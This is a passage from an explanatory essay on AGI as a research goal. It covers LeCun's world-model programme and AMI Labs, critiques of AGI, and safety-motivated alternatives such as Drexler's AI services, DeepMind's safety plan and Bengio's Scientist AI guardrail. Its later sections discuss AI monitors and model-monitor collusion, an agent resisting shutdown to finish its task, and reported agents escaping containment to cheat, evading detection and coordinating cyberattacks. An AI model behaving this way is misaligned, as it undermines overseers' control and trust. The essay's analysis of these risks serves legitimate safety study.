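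In March 2026 a Meta team that included LeCun published an improved model, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026). They doubled the size of the encoder to 2 billion parameters and increased the number of training images from 1 million to 142 million. They had noticed that V-JEPA 2's representations contained only a fragmentary record of where things were in a scene. JEPA's main attraction is that it leaves out useless detail, but V-JEPA 2 had also left out detail that a gripper needs. Its training error had counted only the hidden patches of an image, so the encoder was not trained to keep local detail about the visible ones. Counting both fixed much of the problem, and success at grasping with real robot arms rose by 20%.

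Progress on other tests was slower. In one, a model must predict from video what a person cooking will do one second later. The right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, compared with a previous best of 27.6%. V-JEPA 2.1 raised this only to 40.8%.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris, where he is executive chairman. On March 10, 2026, the company announced in *Official launch* that it had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung, Temasek and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Bloomberg reported in *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) that the company, then less than three months old, was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment.

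AMI Labs has shown much less of its work. Its first disclosed partner, according to VKTR, is Nabla, which makes an AI assistant for doctors. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, founded Nabla and still chairs it, so the deal is weak evidence of outside demand. Michael Rabbat, who co-authored both V-JEPA 2 papers, now leads the company's work on world models. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September he said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products.

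According to Metavert, LeBrun has promised to publish research and release code. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes late-May papers from LeCun's circle as supporting the JEPA approach while showing that current models are still brittle. But V-JEPA 2.1, which has results on real robots, is Meta's work, not the new company's.

AMI Labs also has competition. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes several start-ups that are building world models, including World Labs, whose founder, Fei-Fei Li, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Her company generates three-dimensional scenes, whereas LeCun uses the term only for a model that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Google DeepMind, whose stated goal is AGI, also works on world models, so researchers can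 adopt the approach whichever goal they prefer.

### Whether errors compound in language models

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a formula. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an answer of 100 steps is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps is correct 0.004% of the time. LeCun concludes in his slides that such models are "doomed" and that fixing this would require a major redesign.

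The arithmetic is right only if errors are independent and permanent. A model that writes a false line in a proof can correct it later. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The chance of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but ten times more slowly. The same formula would wrongly predict that almost all large human projects fail, because they involve thousands of steps by people who make mistakes more often than once in a hundred.

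METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured the "time horizon" of models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

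These figures can go into LeCun's formula if each minute of human work counts as a step. A 50% success rate implies an error rate of 1.1% per step over 60 steps and 0.04% over 1,620 steps. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but the rate of fatal errors has fallen greatly in 20 months. The formula allows for this because it does not specify the value of $e$ or whether it can fall, but LeCun's conclusion has failed. His 2024 slides also listed mathematics and the use of tools among the things language models are not good for, but in September 2026 one of OpenAI's general-purpose models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof that a computer has checked.

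LeCun can answer that these are not the systems he meant. He told Manyika that some models now produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which makes them "no longer pure LLMs" and gives them a primitive form of search. His description is fair, but his argument then applies to a kind of system that the leading companies have moved beyond. He has not softened his conclusion. At Brown University in April, he called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered language models a dead end in July.

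His argument about reliability is stronger. A system that succeeds half the time is not good enough for a hospital or a factory, where AMI Labs hopes to sell its systems. If fatal errors arrive at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99%. METR's tasks are also mostly about software and have answers that a program can check, so they are not evidence of how well models perform in the physical world.

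Errors compound in world models too. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, because each one builds on the last. They address this by having the system plan a short way ahead, act, observe the result and plan again. A language model does much the same when it runs a program it has just written, reads the error message and corrects the code.

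### Safety by objectives and guardrails

LeCun also argues for AMI on safety grounds. He said at Brown that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". His claim about agents is too sweeping, since GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to predict the guards' patrols in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, although a game is far easier to predict than a hospital ward. An objective-driven system would check every plan against its predictions before acting, and would act only to satisfy the objectives and guardrails people gave it. In his slides, LeCun calls the guardrails immutable and says they can make such systems safe "by construction". He adds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, even in people.

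The design's aims are easier to inspect and change than a language model's, which, so far as they exist, are spread across billions of weights. In the cup example, an engineer could read the predicted costs before the robot moved and change the guardrail without retraining anything else.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objects that nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that captures what people want. The guardrail in the example protects the laptop, but not the phone beside it or the arm of a child who reaches across the desk. Engineers can add rules for those, but the planner will still select whatever plan has the lowest total cost, including one that scores well only because nobody thought to forbid it. Broader rules have other problems. A system that minimised human pain might sedate everyone. Even without any desire to dominate, a system could act to prevent people from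 switching it off, because being switched off would leave its task undone and so could have a higher cost.

It is not even clear how to write such a rule for a JEPA. The cost module receives only the predicted representation, a set of numbers that the encoder learned to produce without people defining what each one means. V-JEPA 2 avoids this problem by measuring the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of a photograph of the goal. That works for a cup on a table, but a photograph can't express a rule such as "do not hurt anyone". Assran and colleagues leave goals expressed in language to future work.

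Guardrails can also fail because the world model is wrong, and searching through more actions makes this worse. V-JEPA 2 evaluates 8,000 candidate actions before each movement. If 1,000 of them were dangerous and the world model misclassified 1% of those as safe, ten dangerous actions would get past the guardrail, and the planner would choose one of them if it seemed to lead most directly to the goal. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

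His slides propose that developers approach alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, through trial and error and tests in closed environments. He says that people have long designed objectives for humans and "superhuman entities" by making laws. He compares the task to building jet engines, which can be made unreliable in endless ways, though engineers found the few ways that work.

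The comparison with law partly supports Byrnes. Legislators constantly amend laws because people find loopholes. The system copes because courts can punish offenders afterwards and few offenders are stronger than the state. Jet engines became safe through testing, but an engine does not plan around its tests. Trial and error seems a good answer for robot arms, whose failures are small and easy to see, but it is a much weaker one for machines that surpass people in every domain, which LeCun also expects. Some researchers conclude that very capable systems should not be agents, whereas AMI is designed to be one.

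### Whether AMI is narrower than AGI

AMI Labs avoids the term AGI. In July, LeBrun said that he opposed using it and that the company does not chase labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). Yet the company used the phrase "universally intelligent systems" in its launch notice, which is odd because its chairman denies that any intelligence can be general. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and according to the 2024 slides, they will surpass people in all those domains "and more".

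AMI is a different milestone from AGI. A robot that understood its surroundings as well as a cat does, remembered them and planned sensibly could count as AMI, though it would fail almost every definition of AGI. A language model that did most office work better than people would meet some definitions of AGI, but if it had learned about the world mainly from text, it would not meet LeCun's first requirement for AMI.

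The choice of milestone changes what researchers do. In his slides, LeCun urges them to abandon generative models and to use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan fails. Researchers who follow this advice will collect video instead of text and judge progress by robot trials instead of exams. They should also expect to wait, since LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

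AMI has a narrower name than AGI, but its goal is just as broad. If LeCun's programme succeeds, it will produce machines that can do everything people can, and whatever makes an AGI dangerous or valuable will apply to them too. A cat-level robot would be a more modest goal, but LeCun regards it as a step towards those machines.

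## The case against having AGI as a goal at all

LeCun and his colleagues would replace AGI with another single goal, which they have called AMI or superhuman adaptable intelligence. Other critics don't want a single goal to replace it, because they think that AI research should pursue many separate goals or that reaching AGI would change little by itself. Most of these critics wrote in 2024 and 2025, before general-purpose models solved the Navier–Stokes problem or beat people at unfamiliar games. Some of their arguments relied on doubts about what such models could do, while others apply however capable the models become.

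### Six traps in choosing research goals

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that prevent researchers from choosing worthwhile goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though it did not create them.

They call the first the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. They compare AGI with fairness, which has several incompatible mathematical definitions. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants from one group can repay, and 30 of 100 from another. A lender who approves exactly those who can repay treats equally reliable applicants alike, but approves one group at twice the rate of the other. Equal approval rates would mean refusing some people who can repay or lending to some who can't. Two researchers could both want a "fair" system and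 build different ones, just as Chollet and OpenAI both work towards "AGI" but measure different things.

A vague goal also encourages bad science, because nobody can say what result would refute a claim. In one of the paper's examples, researchers said that a model linking objects to their wider visual context showed evidence of "imagination", a word that means much more when people use it about each other. The paper also criticises researchers for often exploring their data, finding something interesting, and then presenting it as if they had set out to test it. This is easier when almost any improvement can count as progress towards AGI.

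Another trap is to present a choice about values as a purely technical one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, calls AGI a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The later paper cites it as the source for treating the definition of AGI as a political question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. Someone has to choose the formula's reference machine, and that choice affects which abilities count most, even though the formula looks neutral.

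The paper uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit it. Researchers also pursue top benchmark scores for reputation and funding, even when the scores are a poor measure of practical use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that ARC-AGI encourages this, and ARC Prize's later evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think had trained on ARC puzzles partly supports their suspicion. But GPT-6 Astra's success on hidden games is harder to attribute to such training.

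The fifth trap, generality debt, takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. Developers who promise a general tool can put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs, and success on data unlike the training data. A hospital might buy a "general" assistant because it reads every kind of document, then discover that it fails on rare diseases. The hospital would then have to specify what the assistant must do and test it, which the developer had postponed.

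Finally, experts in other fields and the people AI affects often have no say in its goals. The paper's example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a problem that came to light in 2015 and, according to the paper, still existed more than eight years later. Few universities can afford the computing power for the largest models, which gives companies a further advantage in setting the field's direction.

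The gorilla error came from image recognition, a narrow use of AI, and researchers chase benchmark scores throughout machine learning. These examples show that the traps exist, but they are weak evidence that pursuing AGI makes them worse. The argument is most convincing for generality debt, where the promise of generality is itself the reason for postponing the work.

The paper recommends that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many of them, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. A specific goal might be to find a particular cancer on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, while missing no more cases than radiologists do. If the field insists on one overarching goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is vaguer than AGI and doesn't meet the paper's first recommendation, since almost any company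 could claim to pursue it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even careful definitions of AGI will not stop the hype, because the term raises such high expectations. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoided some of the traps and that others might do so too. Events in September 2026 support their argument. Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and neither man used Google DeepMind's levels, which had been available for nearly three years, or any other test.

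### Testing a system with no defined scope

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they write that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

Engineers usually start from standard operating conditions. An inspector can test a lift at its maximum load, for example. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that Gebru and Torres argue it is hard to test a system this way when it is advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".

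If evaluators try 3,000 randomly chosen requests and get no dangerous answers, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests would produce one. Even a rate just under 1 in 1,000 could mean nearly a million dangerous answers in a billion conversations. The estimate also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and evaluators cannot know which requests to sample if nobody has decided what the system is for.

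Gebru would therefore build only "well-scoped, well-defined systems" and considers trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’*. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a nonprofit that studies AI's social effects, likewise says that AGI is too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation, as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *DeepMind’s 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*.

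Developers can, however, define the scope of a test without limiting what the system can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how they could argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. They first list the outcomes they consider unacceptable. A red team, acting as attackers, works out plans by which users or the system itself might cause them. The team then designs "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out these plans should also be able to do. If the system fails the proxy tasks, it probably cannot carry out the plans, whatever else it can do.

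This method answers the claim that broad systems cannot be tested at all. But it depends on the red team thinking of the right plans, and it does not show that the system gives sound medical advice. It also stops working once a system can do the proxy tasks. Developers then have to show either that their safeguards would stop the system from causing harm or that it would not try to, and both are harder to establish. Gebru and Torres's objection has therefore grown stronger as models have improved. However, it applies to any broad system, and those already in use would still need testing if AGI were dropped as a goal.

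### The argument from eugenics

Gebru and Torres also make a historical argument, which can be judged separately. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It adds that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

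In the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained the connection between eugenics and AGI. Early eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and some of them also developed transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to become something better than human. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to make this possible. Goertzel is part of the link to AGI because he popularised the term and also wrote a cosmist manifesto about humanity's future in space.

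In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan partly agrees, noting that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster, share many assumptions that outsiders would find strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within decades will give it priority, while others will worry more about problems such as climate change.

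The history also has gaps. Gubrud, who first used the term AGI, was writing about an arms race, and Nilsson wanted machines that could do ordinary jobs. Even a complete history would not settle whether building AGI is a good idea now, because people can have good reasons for a goal that others first adopted for bad ones. Evidence of present harm is more useful. At the Truthdig event, Gebru described Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of the work. Such harm is a reason to protect these workers regardless of what Goertzel believes.

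The engineering objection does not depend on this history. Yoshua Bengio, whom Gebru criticised at the same event for going into "full-blown Doomer mode", co-wrote an article in *Science* with Cohen, Kolt and others arguing that governance should address AI systems that nobody can safely test.

### Who benefits from a vague term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the vagueness of AGI is useful to the people who promise it. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Such a promise excuses a present harm with a future benefit that nobody can check. They say such promises also help to justify public decisions, including a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. AGI had become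 a political goal by then. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told Donald Trump to expect AGI within his term (Tech Policy Press, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*).

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how vagueness sustains such promises. A company that promises a narrowly defined product, such as a new form of insulin, struggles to recover if the product fails, but one that promises AGI can redefine the term and keep its investors. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) adds that stricter disclosure rules would not solve the problem, because once people see AGI as the natural next stage of history, even its critics have to argue on those terms.

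OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft support the argument. The companies reportedly agreed on a precise test for AGI, $100 billion in profit, when money depended on the definition, while the public definition stayed as vague as before. But this does not prove that companies keep the term vague on purpose. Vagueness also helps critics, who can always deny that a new system qualifies.

Hanna and Bender's case also rested partly on doubts about the technology. They wrote that chatbots were good at one thing, predicting words, and that people were wrong to expect them to do science autonomously. That judgement is out of date now that OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They were equally doubtful that AI would solve homelessness, and that doubt is better founded, because housing people takes land, money and political agreement.

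### Why crossing a capability line may change little

In May 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had prompted claims that AGI was here, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalized from such obstacles in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The atomic bomb was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project, they argue, because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be obvious and that its effects will not be immediate.

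AI affects the economy only when people adopt it. Companies have to build useful products, retrain their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count even these as "normal", so the label does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total is

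$$\frac{4}{100} + 6 = 6.04 \text{ years}$$

A hundredfold improvement in one stage makes the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. However able an AI is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if people refuse to let it experiment on patients. They therefore think it makes no sense to test in a laboratory whether a system meets OpenAI's charter definition. Researchers could test whether the system would be able to do the work if allowed, which is what Morris and colleagues recommend, but the result would not predict the system's effect on the world.

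Their main prediction, that a company's declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event", held up well in September 2026. When Brockman declared AGI, no contract depended on it any longer, and interest rates barely moved.

Some of their supporting claims have held up less well. They thought general agents were suitable only for tasks where errors do little harm, and pointed out that no useful travel-booking agent existed yet. Astra can now lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. But it failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, so their advice that businesses test such systems carefully before relying on them is still sound.

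A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it does not show that the argument is wrong. A more serious objection is that some harms do not depend on wide adoption. One criminal group with a capable model could attack a hospital's computers even if no industry had reorganised around AI. A capable system could also gain power that nobody granted it, for example by finding security flaws and using them to gain access.

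Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one important exception. If AI could improve itself without limit, progress might become discontinuous, and they want early warning systems for this. But they say AGI is the wrong warning sign, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. This argument doesn't depend on doubts about AI's capabilities.

### A concept that people may never agree on

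In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people who fully understand them will never stop disputing their proper use. "Democracy" is a standard example. Calling a country democratic praises it as well as describing it, so people with different values will apply the word differently even if they agree on all the facts.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI partly fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. The term expresses approval, combines several abilities, and changes in meaning as new cases appear, and rival groups use it knowing that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets Gallie's other conditions. It predicts only that more evidence about what systems can do will not be enough to end the dispute.

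Pennanen's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021) concludes that attempts to prove that Gallie's essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), instead compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If she is right, a better theory should eventually replace the concept, which no new science could do if the concept were essentially contested.

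The practical proposal works under either diagnosis. Before claiming that a system is AGI, people should settle the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the rule for certifying success. They should also disclose who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict and who may change the rules. Brockman's September 2026 claim would not have met these requirements, because the charter specifies neither the comparison group nor the tasks, and nobody was responsible for certifying the result.

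These requirements would make claims easier to check, but rival groups could still choose different definitions and reach opposite verdicts. Nobody yet knows whether other people would give the same scores, because the paper's author tried out the procedure alone, on one example from each of five families of definitions and on the view that no single definition is possible. The procedure is meant for public verdicts with legal or financial consequences, and the paper accepts that people who only want to coordinate their work can tolerate a vaguer term.

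### A vague destination and a clear direction

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the vague term "AGI" by comparing it to "the Bay Area" as the destination of a drive. People driving from New York to San Francisco can share a car almost the whole way with people going to San Jose. A vague destination can still give them a clear direction, and disputes about exactly where to go grow as they get near.

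This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers can't work towards AGI without agreeing on what it is. In 2015, better learning, language and planning would have brought AI closer to nearly every definition. The comparison to a trip to California also explains why the arguments became fiercer in 2026, when one model could meet some definitions and fail others. But it assumes that everyone wants to reach AGI. Gebru doesn't, and LeCun thinks that the companies training language models have chosen an approach that won't get them there.

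A shared goal can also help researchers pool money, data and tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that diverse groups are often better at solving problems, and that AI researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry backed expert systems, which relied on handwritten rules. The history of deep learning supports both sides. It survived because a few people ignored the prevailing goal, but it produced today's general models only after companies concentrated enormous resources on it. Ten projects that split the computing power for one very large model might produce ten useful specialised systems, or ten systems too small to show what a larger one could do.

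Irving's comparison to travellers gives less support to AGI as a goal now that researchers are close to it. A laboratory might spend its next billion dollars on long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues' definition favours, on learning from fewer examples, which Chollet's favours, or on robots that could do manual jobs. Ten years ago all three would have counted as progress towards AGI, and the laboratory could have put off choosing between them. Today they are competing projects, and a laboratory needs a more specific goal to choose between them.

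## Narrower targets chosen for safety

Several researchers propose narrower goals than AGI for safety reasons. They want most of the benefits people expect from AGI, including faster science, without the part they consider most dangerous, usually a system's pursuit of its own goals. Whether a narrower goal is worthwhile depends on how hard it would be to make a general, autonomous agent safe.

### What a safety argument for a general agent has to cover

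*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. Shah and colleagues assume a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a level that Morris and colleagues called "Virtuoso AGI" and they rename "Exceptional AGI". They find it plausible that developers will build systems this powerful by 2030, and they see nothing in current methods that would stop progress at the human level. They leave new risks from superintelligence to future work.

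Shah and colleagues sort the dangers mainly by who is at fault. In misuse, a person tells the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend. A mistake involves no bad intent, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people or systems interact badly, although no single one is at fault. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering can deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create.

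The proposed defence against misalignment has two parts. Developers first try to train the model to pursue the intended goals. Because people can't easily judge the work of a system more capable than they are, copies of the model would point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. In case this training fails, developers also treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and using other AI systems to monitor it.

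If each defence fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But the monitor may be a similar model with similar faults. If it misses half the cases in which the first model is misaligned, both fail one time in 200. Shah and colleagues therefore want any argument based on monitoring to account for possible collusion between the model and its monitor.

Shah and colleagues warned in April 2025 that developers might soon be unable to argue that their systems were incapable of severe harm. Developers would be left with harder arguments, such as that they understand a model's workings well enough to certify it. The researchers considered themselves far from that level of understanding.

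Later events have made the task look harder. In September 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

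In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that researchers were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind. He started from how engineers develop AI, by building products for particular tasks, and called these products services. A service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and it can be superhuman at it. Comprehensive AI services would together cover everything people want done, including developing new services. The collection would be as general as an AGI, but no part of it would need long-term goals.

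Suppose a health ministry wants a drug for a parasitic disease. One service reads the scientific literature and lists proteins the parasite needs to survive. Another designs molecules that might block them, and a third, from a different supplier, predicts which molecules would poison people. A planning service drafts several plans for laboratory tests, with the cost of each, and officials choose one. Robots run the tests, and a statistical service analyses the results.

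If no existing service can predict whether the molecules will get through the parasite's outer membrane, the ministry orders a new one. AI-development services collect the data, train a predictor and check it for errors before release. Each generation of services can help build the next, so AI research could accelerate without any system rewriting itself.

A single agent with the goal of curing the disease might resist being switched off, or resist an official who cancelled the project. The toxicity service has no such reason to resist, because its job ends when it returns its predictions and its developers never trained it on whether the drug succeeded.

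Contrary to Drexler's picture, companies now often use the same general model for translation, programming and research, because training one model for everything has worked so well. An engineer can still run that model as a bounded service by giving each copy one job and no access to anything else. But then only the software around the model limits what it does, whereas AlphaFold itself can only predict protein shapes, whatever its instructions are.

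A newer proposal would again limit the scope of the models themselves. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "domain-specific superintelligence", in which small models each become superhuman in one field. Developers would train them on examples generated from explicit structures, such as a map of medical facts and how they relate. Another small model, the orchestrator, would divide a question about a new drug between a legal model and a biochemical one, then combine their answers.

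Belova and colleagues argue mainly from energy use and depth of reasoning, not safety. They say that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, though OpenAI's recent protein designs weaken that claim. Any gain in safety would come from the narrowness of the specialist models, since a model limited to biochemistry would be bad at hacking. But Belova and colleagues expect the specialists together to approach the breadth of AGI, so a safety assessment would have to cover the orchestrator and everything it can call on.

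### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, would keep general intelligence in a single system but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent and have practically no affordances. The proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no preferences about what happens in the world, and it would output only probabilities and the explanations behind them.

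The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the observations and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the evidence. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. LeCun's objective-driven AI also has a world model, but uses it to choose actions that achieve a goal.

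Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. Suppose a bank's director writes, "This bank is safe." An ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI would learn only that the director wrote the sentence. It could then consider possible reasons, such as that the bank is safe or that the director is hiding losses, and estimate how likely the bank is to be safe. In principle, it would learn a lot about how people deceive each other without learning to do it itself.

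The Scientist AI's training would also not depend on what happens after it gives an answer. Companies commonly train chatbots on human approval, which can reward flattery. The Scientist AI would instead be scored only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance.

Predictions can still influence events. If the system predicted that a bank would fail, depositors might withdraw their money and make it fail. They might leave their money there if it predicted that the bank would survive, and the bank would then survive. Either prediction would be accurate, so training for accuracy would not determine which one the system made. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The prediction then can't affect the outcome it describes, but it may be wrong if people do see it.

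Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can help choose scientific experiments by estimating probabilities, without being an agent. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results will show which is right, while one for which they predict the same result can't distinguish them. A program can rank experiments by how much uncertainty each should remove, and people can decide which to carry out.

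### Using a predictor to check an agent

Bengio and colleagues expect other developers to build agents anyway, so they also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high.

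For example, an agent that maintains a hospital's computers might propose to delete a folder of old files. The guardrail gives a 90% probability to the theory that the files are duplicates, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. It gives a 10% probability to the theory that some are the only copies of patients' records, in which case the chance of harm is 50%. The total risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051$$

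With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. Building one is therefore expensive, because the builder has to keep up with the companies that make the strongest agents. Someone also has to choose the limit. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts users 100 times a day, which gives them a strong reason to raise the limit.

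In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical argument that the predictor itself is unlikely to be dangerous. They consider all the predictors that training might produce and group them by how well they meet the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. $C$ is the most by which training multiplies that share. Then

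$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for thinking both numbers are small but do not measure them in a trained system.

They expect $R$ to be small because a serious catastrophe would usually require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 independent safety checks, each with a 1% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of passing them all would be $10^{-40}$. But checks by one predictor are not independent. If its data contained nothing about a new toxin, the predictor might honestly approve every step of making the toxin. The safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes, and leaves open whether the data are good enough for the predictor to recognise the relevant dangers.

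The case for a small $C$ is more important. Dangerous predictors may be extremely rare among random neural networks, but this does not show that training will avoid them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training finds those. Bengio and colleagues answer that training rewards accuracy and never directly rewards harm. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system that developers train to get results. But a network might still develop goal-seeking as a by-product of becoming accurate, and researchers can only find out by training such predictors and testing them.

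### What LawZero has built

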